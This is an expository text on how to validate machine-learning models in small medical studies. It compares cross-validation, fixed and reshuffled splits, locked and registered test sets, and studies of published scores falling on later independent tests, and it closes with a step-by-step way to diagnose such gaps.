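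The medical data were chest radiographs, 23% of which showed pneumonia, and photographs of skin lesions, 19.5% of which were malignant or premalignant. The test sets had 21,348 radiographs and 2,003 skin images. The development samples had 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 images. For each size, Buturović drew five samples and ran each with five random seeds, giving 25 paired runs per condition. The table shows cross-validation minus the fixed split for ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs.

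| Images | Development size | Change in absolute gap | Change in test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 100 | −0.116 | +0.051 |
| Chest radiographs | 300 | −0.030 | +0.012 |
| Chest radiographs | 1,000 | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Chest radiographs | 3,000 | −0.012 | +0.002 |
| Skin lesions | 100 | −0.109 | +0.007 |
| Skin lesions | 300 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
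| Skin lesions | 3,000 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Cross-validation had the smaller average gap in every row. A second network design, a vision transformer, gave almost the same pattern on the radiographs, where cross-validation reduced the gap by 0.109 at 100 images and by 0.011 at 3,000.

The size of the validation set explains much of the selection bias. With 100 radiographs, a fixed split leaves 20 for validation, about five of them with pneumonia. For a true AUROC of 0.80, the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.13 with 20 images and 0.06 with all 100. The search picks the highest of 50 such scores, so noisier scores lead to more selection bias.

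Test AUROC changed much less. The main exception was a gain of 0.051 on 100 radiographs (95% interval 0.014 to 0.088). Averaging the seeds within each sample instead gave an interval that included zero. With at least 1,000 images, no protocol produced a noticeably better model.

Cross-validation needed 250 fits per search instead of 50, and the whole experiment took several weeks on one graphics card. Buturović compared the protocols at equal numbers of configurations, not equal computing time, so the results do not show what a researcher could gain by using the extra fits for several random splits. The estimates of how results vary between samples are also rough, because there were only five development samples per size.

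The absolute gap does not show whether a score was too high or too low, though selection bias probably made most of the winning scores too high.

The gap was negligible under all three protocols on a third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects. Even the smallest development sample had 2,000 images, and the score averaged 200 AUROCs, one per class. The sample size and the averaging both make the validation score more stable.

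### A new split for every configuration

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) show in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that scoring each configuration on different cases can lead to a better final model, even though it may seem unfair.

With a fixed split, all configurations share the same validation cases, so chance affects the scores of similar configurations in similar ways. If the cases happen to favor a poor region of the search space, the whole region scores well and the search converges there. Reshuffling the split for each configuration makes these chance effects vary between configurations. When many good configurations lie close together, at least one of them is likely to get a favorable split and be selected. But an isolated poor configuration can also get a favorable split.

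Whether reshuffling the split for each configuration helps depends on the problem. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting, Nagler and colleagues found that it helped when performance changed little around the best configuration and the noise in neighbouring scores was weakly correlated. When the noise was strongly correlated, a fixed split shifted all the scores up or down together and left their order almost intact, so reshuffling only made the ranking noisier.

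In large-sample theory, reshuffling (drawing new splits for each configuration) multiplies the correlation between two configurations' holdout scores by α, the share of cases held out, because two random splits have only some of their validation cases in common. Reshuffling has almost no effect in k-fold cross-validation, because every case is scored once however the folds are drawn.

Reshuffling the validation split for each configuration makes the winning score less trustworthy because it reduces the correlation between scores. Suppose 50 configurations are all 70% accurate, and their scores on the same cases correlate at 0.75. With 100 cases, the formula for the expected winning score gives an upward bias of 5.2 points for five-fold cross-validation and 11.5 points for a fixed split of 20 validation cases. Reshuffling that split lowers the correlation to 0.15 and raises the bias to 21.2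 points.

The tuning runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed in detail came from Nagler and colleagues, who used tables of 500 to 5,000 cases. With AUROC as the measure, a single reshuffled split gave final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the model fits. With log loss, reshuffling usually made the final model worse in small samples.

Schneider and colleagues found that, with a single split and AUROC, reshuffling reduced the odds of overtuning by 23%. It also reduced test regret, which is how far the chosen configuration falls short of the truly best one tried, by 0.0057, but widened the gap between validation and test results by 0.055. Across all measures and resampling schemes combined, however, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common.

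In the image experiment, reshuffling again had a larger average gap than the fixed split in 11 of the 12 medical conditions, but this time it did not consistently improve test AUROC.

A smaller gap between cross-validation and test scores does not necessarily mean a better model. A rule that calls every patient healthy has an AUROC gap of zero but is useless. A researcher who judged protocols by the gap would reject reshuffling even where it finds better configurations.

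Cross-validation serves both goals when the researcher has enough computing time. In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, the baseline setup used a single fixed split, and the chosen configuration fell short of the best one by about 1.1 points. Five-fold cross-validation reduced this shortfall by 0.6 points when run once and by 0.7 when repeated five times. Both versions also narrowed the gap.

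### When a locked test set is worth its cost

Readers of a paper often cannot check whether the researcher kept every step of the pipeline inside the folds. Leaks from steps done outside the folds cannot inflate the score on a test set that nobody on the team has seen.

One argument for splitting, from Dobbin and Simon, is that researchers have misused cross-validation so often that many journals and reviewers distrust it. They also note that in a large collaboration where several groups build competing models, a neutral party can keep the test set under "lock and key" until the models are finished.

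This is consistent with the warning by Collins and colleagues about repeated splitting, because a lock prevents it. The two sides disagree more about what journals should require. Collins and colleagues call it outdated for journals to reject papers that lack an external validation, and say the requirement encourages researchers to run tests that are too small or unrepresentative. They would build the model from all the data and leave external validation to later studies.

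Most random splits in published papers provide little protection against tuning to the test set, since the people who build the model also hold the test labels. Withholding the labels also doesn't reduce the noise from a small test set. *MS-MLB*, a multiple sclerosis benchmark, held out 29 of 144 people, 20 with the disease and nine without. Each misclassified healthy person lowered the specificity, the share of healthy people correctly identified, by 11 percentage points. A support vector machine ranked first in nested cross-validation but sixth on the held-out people, where gradient boosting ranked first. With so few people, the held-out ranking is weak evidence for preferring gradient boosting.

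### Freezing the model before new cases arrive

A team that is still recruiting can finish its model before collecting the test data. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, propose doing this with registered models. Researchers develop a model freely on the first participants, then publish it with all its weights and preprocessing steps. Only then do they recruit the participants whose data will test it, so no information from the test data can leak into the model.

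Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, suits this work badly because they need data to set the hyperparameters. Registering the finished model avoids this problem. Gallitto and colleagues cite two earlier studies that froze models after only 39 and 25 participants and then tested them on new people.

The team still has to decide when to stop developing. A fixed 80:20 split may leave too few people to test a weak model, or keep adding training cases after performance has levelled off. Adaptive splitting postpones the decision:

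1. Fix the total number of participants, the smallest acceptable test set and the target power, which is the probability that the test will detect better-than-chance performance.
2. After every ten or so new participants, retrain and tune the model and estimate its performance by cross-validation.
3. From that estimate, calculate the power of a test on the participants still to come.
4. Stop developing when the power has fallen to the target, usually 80%, or when only the smallest acceptable test set remains. The team can also stop when the learning curve promises too little further improvement.
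5. Freeze and publish the model, recruit the remaining participants, and score the model on them once.

Looking at the data repeatedly in step 2 does not bias the test, because the test participants arrive after the last look.

Gallitto and colleagues simulated this on four existing datasets, feeding in the cases gradually and repeating each simulation 100 times. Two of the datasets were for classification:

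| Task | Total cases | Share for development | Cases left for testing | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer from cell images | 49 | 21% | about 39 | 89.6% |
| Breast cancer from cell images | 150 | 92% | about 12 | 94.4% |
| Autism from brain scans | 400 | 41% | about 236 | 62.6% |
| Autism from brain scans | 599 | 82% | about 108 | 65.5% |

The adaptive rule kept more cases for testing when the total was small. With small samples, fixed 80:20 and 90:10 splits often failed to reach significance, and a 50:50 split usually gave a worse model. The adaptive rule did not always reach significance either. For predicting age from 49 brain scans, the reported p-value was 0.07.

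A significant result also provides little information about how accurate the model is. With 12 test cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 76%. A team that wants to know the accuracy can replace the power criterion with a limit on the width of the confidence interval, as Gallitto and colleagues suggest. The rule will then reserve more cases for testing.

The simulations drew their test and training cases from the same datasets, so they show how the rule handles new people from those sources. To learn how a model performs elsewhere, a team has to recruit test participants at another site, and it can register the model in the same way before doing so.

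### Designs by sample size, tuning and purpose

The sample sizes in this table are rough guides, because a strong signal needs fewer cases and a rare class needs more. In every design, preprocessing and feature selection are fitted using only the training data.

| Cases | Tuning | Purpose | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | None | Estimate accuracy | Repeated k-fold cross-validation, or the bootstrap correction for simple regressions |
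| Under 100 | Many configurations | Estimate the accuracy of the tuned procedure | Repeated nested cross-validation |
| 100 to a few thousand | Few hyperparameters | Choose a good model | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated if fits are cheap, without reporting the winning score as the accuracy |
| 100 to a few thousand | Many configurations of a slow model | Choose a good model | Five folds if affordable. Otherwise one split, with reshuffling worth trying for AUROC on tabular data from about 500 cases |
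| Several hundred or more | Any | Convince outsiders, or compare models from several teams | About a third of the cases locked away with a neutral party |
| Several hundred or more, from several sites | Any | Predict performance at a new site | Leave out one site at a time and repeat the tuning each time |
| Recruitment still under way | Any | Test one finished model | Registered model, with a fixed or adaptive split |
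| Tens of thousands | Any | Estimate accuracy | One split, since resampling adds little |

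## Comparing published scores with later test results

Readers with only the published papers can compare scores across many studies, or look for models that someone later tested on new cases. Both kinds of evidence suggest that small studies often report scores that are too high, although several projects found close agreement between published scores and later test results.

### Fifty-five studies of autism

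Vabalas and colleagues began their 2019 paper by surveying studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. They searched the literature up to April 2019 and kept the 55 studies that reported accuracy for two classes. The median sample size was 80 people. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variance in accuracy. The pattern held for the 41 brain-imaging studies (−0.64) and for nine studies of other kinds (−0.90). Among the five motion-tracking studies the correlation was −0.61, which could easily be due to chance.

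In surveys of other conditions, reported accuracy also tends to fall as sample size grows. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2019) cites a review by Neuhaus and Popescu that found correlations between sample size and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Learning curves would lead us to expect positive correlations, because models trained on more people should perform better.

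Leakage could produce this pattern by itself, since it inflates scores most when cases are few.

Selective publication could make small studies report higher accuracy than large ones even if every study were sound. Suppose that every model has a true accuracy of 60%, and that journals publish a study only if its accuracy beats guessing at the one-sided 5% level. A study of 20 people then needs 15 correct predictions, so every published accuracy is at least 75%, and the average is 78%. With 80 people the published average is 64%, and with 1,000 people it is 60%. For every published study of 20 people, about seven others would remain unpublished. But a study of 80 people would almost never reach 90% by chance if the true accuracy were 60%, so selective publication could not plausibly explain a score that high.

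The task may also be easier in small studies. A team that recruits 40 patients at one clinic and scans them on one machine gets a more uniform group than a consortium that pools twenty sites. The team's score could be correct for people like those 40 and still overestimate performance on patients elsewhere.

The survey cannot separate these explanations, because none of the 55 accuracies comes with a later test of the same model.

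### Drawing small studies from a large one

Flint and colleagues drew all their small simulated studies from one large dataset, which removed leakage and differences in recruitment from the comparison. The dataset contained brain scans of 934 people with depression and 934 healthy people. A linear support vector machine trained and tested on the full dataset was 61% accurate. In an earlier competition on the same data, 49 teams had reached 60% to 65% on a large independent test set, whereas many smaller published studies report 80% or more.

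They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample. In two further experiments they varied only the number of training cases, with a test set of 300 people, or only the number of test cases, with one model trained on 1,254 people. The table gives the range of accuracies over the 1,000 draws and their standard deviation in percentage points.

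| What varied | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study, scored by leave-one-out | 10% to 95% (SD 15) | 35% to 81% (SD 6) |
| The training set only | 32% to 69% (SD 7.1) | 51% to 70% (SD 3.0) |
| The test set only | 35% to 95% (SD 10) | 51% to 79% (SD 4) |

No model trained on 20 people exceeded 69% accuracy when tested on 300 people. Accuracies of 95% appeared only when models were tested on 20 people. The pattern was similar for 48 other pipelines, including random forests and versions with feature selection, and for a dummy classifier that guessed from the class proportions.

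The errors in this experiment went in both directions. With leave-one-out cross-validation on 20 people, scores reached 70% or more in 13% of the draws, but many others fell well below 61%. Chance alone therefore cannot explain why the published literature is too optimistic. The low scores must also be missing from it, which Flint and colleagues attribute to publication bias. The experiment did not test the effect of narrower recruitment, because every small sample was drawn at random from the same mixed pool.

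### Held-out cases from the same source

*Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to predict autism that shows what tuning can add to cross-validation scores, even when participants have good reason to avoid it. The organizers gave 146 participants the brain scans of 1,150 people and kept those of 967 others private. Most of the private scans came from the same international collection as the public ones, and the rest came from a Paris hospital. Participants saw their cross-validation scores on the public data, averaged over eight random splits with 20% of the people held out, but they knew that the prizes depended on the private data.

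Final submissions with a public AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on the private data. Those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage. Over the three months of the challenge, public scores rose without a comparable rise in private ones. Scores fell the most from public to private data for deep-learning submissions, while those for logistic regression and linear support vector machines were stable.

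All this effort produced small gains on the private data. The organisers' simple starting model, which divided the brain into 39 regions, had an AUROC of 0.716. Switching to a map of 249 regions raised it to 0.790, and the best of the 589 submissions reached 0.799.

This challenge was carefully designed but still had a data leak. After it closed, Traut and colleagues discovered that 56 people from the Paris hospital were also in the international collection. When they removed the duplicates and rescored the submissions, the order of the ten winners changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.77).

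On much larger datasets, repeated use of the same scoring cases caused little overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) analysed 120 Kaggle classification competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle divides the test cases into a public part, whose score participants see after every submission, and a private part, whose score decides the winner. Both parts usually come from one random split, so the private part is a held-out test set. The difference between the public and private scores measures overfitting to the public part and does not involve cross-validation.

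Public and private scores agreed closely in most competitions. Among the best 10% of submissions, which had adapted most to the public cases, public scores typically exceeded private scores by less than one percentage point. Five of the 34 competitions that used accuracy had noticeably higher public than private scores. The organisers of one had not split the cases at random. Another had only 90 public test cases, two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

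Sample size explains most of the contrast with the autism challenge. Among the competitions that used accuracy, the one with the most submissions received 35,247 and had about 249,000 public test cases. If every submission had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores were independent, the best public score would exceed 70% by only about 0.4 percentage points. With 100 test cases, it would exceed it by 19 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against this kind of overfitting, but almost no study that recruits patients can get that many.

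### Gene-expression classifiers on later patients

The largest set of paired cross-validation and independent test scores from small studies comes from molecular medicine. Castaldi, Dahabreh and Ioannidis, in *An empirical assessment of validation practices for molecular classifiers*, collected 35 studies that had tested a classifier on independent patients. Of these, 28 also reported a cross-validation score.

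| Measure | Median in cross-validation | Median in independent validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 88% |
| Specificity | 98% | 81% |

The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy, was 3.26 times as high in cross-validation as on new patients (95% interval 2.04 to 5.21). At that ratio, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity on new patients would have about 88% for both in cross-validation.

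Castaldi and colleagues found that most of the studies had used cross-validation practices likely to inflate the score. But the independent patients could also have differed from the original ones, so those practices may not explain the whole drop. The true drop may be larger than the table shows, because researchers whose classifier failed on new patients had less reason to publish the result.

Most of these studies had too little statistical power to reliably detect a drop in their own results. Their median power to detect a 20% fall was 36% for sensitivity and 29% for specificity. Castaldi and colleagues checked 758 papers that cited the original studies and found only one further independent validation.

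The MAQC Consortium (2010), a large collaboration led by the US Food and Drug Administration, found much better agreement with the same type of data. In *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*, 36 teams used six gene-expression datasets to predict 13 outcomes, such as survival in multiple myeloma or liver damage in rats. The training sets had 70 to 340 samples. Teams submitted their analysis plans for review, froze their models, and only then received the validation samples, most of which came from later patients or animals.

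Across 18,060 models, the internal and external scores correlated at 0.84. Before the validation, the consortium had nominated one model for each of the 13 outcomes, and the scores of these models correlated at 0.95.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Subtracting the same amount from every external score would leave them unchanged, so they do not show that the average gap was zero. They also depend on how much the outcomes differed in difficulty. Two of the 13 outcomes were the patient's sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were random labels, which are impossible to predict. The consortium disguised all four from the teams. Any reasonable method would score high on sex and near zero on the random labels in both datasets, which by itself raises the correlation.

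The result still shows that cross-validation on a few hundred cases can distinguish a predictable outcome from an unpredictable one. Reviewing the analysis plans and freezing the models probably helped by giving the teams fewer chances to leak information or keep tuning after seeing a result.

### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Models have done worse when tested across clinical trials. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024) tested models that predict how patients with schizophrenia will respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models were highly accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in other trials, though a few pairs of trials were exceptions, according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine. Pooling several trials to predict the one left out did not help. The failure did not depend on the algorithm (elastic net or random forest)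 or on whether response meant a 25% or a 50% fall in symptoms.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, dispute the pessimistic reading. The original analysis used 217 predictors for 1,513 people in five trials and had an average balanced accuracy of 0.54. They attribute the low accuracy to peaking, in which adding predictors beyond a certain point makes a model worse, especially when there are few cases. Their models, which used 33 predictors and data from 4,634 people in 18 trials, averaged 0.64, and 0.67 on a further 1,463 people from trials that compared two active drugs.

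Hieronymus and colleagues changed the number of people and the number of predictors together, from about seven people per predictor to 140, so their comparison does not show which change mattered more. Too many noisy predictors would lower a properly computed cross-validation score within a trial as well as the score in another trial, so peaking does not explain why the within-trial scores were so much higher. Their argument is therefore only about how accurate such models could become.

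The results for depression are better but still modest. In *Generalizability of treatment outcome prediction*, researchers trained models on one antidepressant trial and tested them on another, using 225 patients from the United States and 138 from Canada. The best models combined clinical features with the connectivity of one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, and transferred moderately well between the trials.

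Adding more studies to a meta-analysis reduces chance error but cannot remove a bias that many of them share. A 2024 meta-analysis of treatment prediction in depression found a log diagnostic odds ratio of 2.53 for brain scans and 1.62 for clinical variables. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both are about 78% for brain scans and 69% for clinical variables. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* that leakage in the underlying studies carried over into these pooled estimates.

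*Blood-based identification of non-responders to anti-TNF therapy in rheumatoid arthritis* (2015) used gene activity in blood to predict which patients would not benefit from a common class of drugs. The study had 116 patients in four independently collected datasets, and the researchers left out one dataset at a time for testing. The AUROCs were 0.82, 0.90, 0.57 and 0.57. The researchers judged the mean of 0.71 to be generally consistent with ten-fold cross-validation, but it conceals the disagreement between datasets.

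The training sets in that study had 72 to 101 patients, so the left-out datasets had 15 to 44. With 29 patients split evenly between the two classes, an AUROC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.10. The spread from 0.57 to 0.90 is somewhat wider than chance would usually produce. The mean does not show that the test could be anywhere from useful to worthless at a fifth clinic.

*PKIDB-informed molecular profiling improves reproducible prediction of cancer kinase-inhibitor response* (2026) trained models on one laboratory screen of cancer drugs and tested them on an earlier screen that shared 25 of the drugs. The AUROC on the earlier screen was 0.706 under one definition of sensitivity and 0.692 under another. Cross-validation within the training screen gave higher scores, even though it tested the models on drugs left out of training. Leaving out drugs tests how well a model predicts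 responses to new compounds, but not how well it handles another laboratory's concentrations and measurement protocol. The external test had 22,570 pairs of a drug and a cell line, but they covered only 25 drugs, so it provides much less evidence about new drugs than the number of pairs suggests.

### When the population changes

A model can score lower on an external test set even when the researchers made no mistake, partly because scores depend on how varied the cases are. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to build a model of depression severity from five features, including general functioning, neuroticism and emotional abuse in childhood. They then tested it on nine external samples. The correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73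 in a sample of hospital inpatients.

Part of that range may come from differences in the people sampled rather than in the model. For example, if the correlation is 0.60 in one sample, it falls to 0.35 in another where the predictions vary half as much, even though the model's typical error is the same.

The autism challenge had an external test of this kind. Traut and colleagues combined the ten best submissions into one predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.80 on the private data. It did slightly better on the patients from the new hospital than on the rest. On 628 people from a separate European project, its AUROC was only 0.721. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, this drop of 0.08 is about three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Choosing the winners by their private scores may have inflated the 0.80 by up to 0.02. Traut and colleagues suspect that the rest of the drop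 reflects differences in IQ, which averaged 99 among the autistic people in the European sample and 106 in the public data.

The share of positive cases can also differ between training and validation data. In the MAQC data on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 9% of the training patients and 22% of the validation patients were positive for overall survival. A threshold chosen on the training patients may then be too high or too low for the validation patients, even if the model ranks both groups equally well.

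Models can also learn to recognise where a case came from. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* reports a balanced accuracy of about 62% on pooled brain measurements from 5,365 people, which fell to about 52% after a statistical adjustment to remove differences between scanning sites. If some sites had contributed mostly patients and others mostly healthy people, a model could have gained accuracy by recognising the site. The adjustment might also have removed some real signal if the patients at different sites were ill in different ways.

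The depression data of Flint and colleagues give a rough estimate of how accurate such a shortcut could be. The first cohort had 724 patients and 285 healthy people, and the second had 582 patients and 649 healthy people. A rule that ignored the brain data and called everyone in the first cohort depressed and everyone in the second healthy would be about 62% accurate on the balanced sample. The support vector machine was 61% accurate. Flint and colleagues found that varying the mix of scanners had a negligible effect, so their model may not have used this shortcut, but the similar accuracies are a reason for caution.

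A held-out test set cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because a random split puts people from every site in both the training and test sets. The cross-validation score and the held-out result would agree, but both would overestimate performance at a new hospital.

A change in time can have the same effect as a change in place. In *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability*, Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2018) repeated a study of dropout from online courses. The original researchers had used cross-validation on a single course and concluded that an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, clearly beat the other methods. Gardner and colleagues ran the comparison on 45 courses, using seven measures of weekly activity, such as the number of videos a student had watched. They scored each algorithm by five-fold cross-validation and on a later session of the same course, because a university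 would want to predict dropout in later sessions.

Cross-validation slightly but consistently overestimated performance on the later session, and this bias was often larger than the differences between the algorithms. On the later sessions the LSTM was among the worst methods, with the lowest average of all in weeks 4 and 5. Gardner and colleagues did no tuning, so selection bias cannot explain the gap in their own results, and the most likely cause is the change from one session to the next. The original study did not report how its hyperparameters were chosen, so Gardner and colleagues suspect that a flexible model had overfitted the single dataset.

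### A procedure for reading a gap

The possible causes of a gap between a published score and a later test result call for different responses, so it helps to check them in a fixed order. Chance comes first, because a gap that chance can explain is no reason to accuse anyone of a mistake.

1. **Test the gap against chance.** Make sure that both scores use the same measure and count the same unit, such as people and not recordings. Then divide the gap by its standard error, after widening the error bar of the cross-validation score. If the result is below about two, report the gap with its interval and do not assign it a cause.
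2. **Look for leakage.** Read the methods for any step that used all the cases before the folds were made, for people who appear on both sides of a split, and for features that would be unavailable in practice. With access to the code, shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline.
3. **Count the configurations tried.** Include algorithms, feature sets and preprocessing variants that the researchers compared on the same cases. Estimate the selection bias from that number and the standard error, and see how much of the gap it could fill.
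4. **Compare the populations.** Set the training and test cases side by side by site, date, equipment, age, severity and share of positive cases.

A nonsignificant result in the first step does not show that the cross-validation score was accurate. If ten small studies in a field all show positive gaps, together they are evidence that cross-validation scores in that field tend to be too high, even if chance could explain each gap separately.

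Researchers who have both a held-out test set and an external one can narrow down why test results fall below the cross-validation score. If performance drops on the held-out cases, the likely causes are leakage and selection bias in the cross-validation. If it drops only on the external cases, a change of population is more likely. However, some leaks also reach the held-out cases, as when features are selected on the whole dataset before the split. These leaks inflate both the cross-validation and held-out scores, so the resulting drop appears only on the external cases and looks like a change of population.

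Training a fresh model on the new cases can help explain a low test result. If cross-validation on the new cases alone also gives a low score, either the original score was inflated or the new population is harder to predict. If it gives a high score, the outcome is predictable in both populations but the useful features differ. The MAQC Consortium included this check by having the teams repeat the whole exercise with the training and validation sets swapped.

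### Reading a 95% accuracy for autism

Traut and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Bi and colleagues that reported an accuracy above 95% for diagnosing autism from brain scans of 50 autistic people and 42 others. Traut and colleagues note that an algorithm this accurate would agree with the diagnosis about as well as expert clinicians agree with each other. Nobody tested that model in the challenge, so the challenge results measure only how well models predicted autism from the same kind of data with 1,150 people available for training.

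The challenge reported an AUROC, which must be converted to an accuracy before the scores can be compared. If the predictions in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 allows an accuracy of at most about 72% with balanced classes. At one published operating point, the combined predictor detected 89% of autistic people and wrongly flagged 50% of the others, which is a balanced accuracy of about 69% and consistent with that limit.

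An accuracy above 95% means at least 88 correct predictions out of 92, which is about 24 points above 72%. If the true accuracy were 72%, the binomial standard error with 92 people would be 4.7 points, or 7.5 after multiplying it by the factor of 1.6 used earlier. Even with the larger figure, the gap is about three standard errors, which would very rarely occur by chance in a single study.

Bi and colleagues extracted their features and validated the classifier on the same 92 people. That is legitimate if they repeated every label-based choice using only the training folds. If they did not, the error from this leakage could be large enough to explain the whole gap. In the earlier example, the same mistake produced an accuracy of about 92% from pure noise, and brain connectivity data easily provide thousands of features. Checking whether this happened would require the study's methods section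 and code.

Tuning alone would be unlikely to produce the score. Even with the wider standard error, several hundred independent configurations would be needed for the best score to average 95%. Scores from the same people are far from independent, and if they correlate at 0.75, billions of configurations would be needed.

A more uniform sample of 92 people could be easier to classify than the challenge's mixture of ages and scanners. But to reach 95% accuracy, the average predictions for the two groups would have to be almost three times as far apart, relative to their spread, as they were in the challenge. Accuracy in the challenge also kept rising as Traut and colleagues added people from more sites, which is evidence against the idea that a more uniform sample is easier to classify.

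Leakage is therefore the first thing to check, and the main alternative explanation is an unusually easy sample. Rerunning the pipeline with shuffled labels would expose many leaks of this kind. Testing the frozen model on a few hundred people from other sites would show how much of the 95% carries over to new patients.
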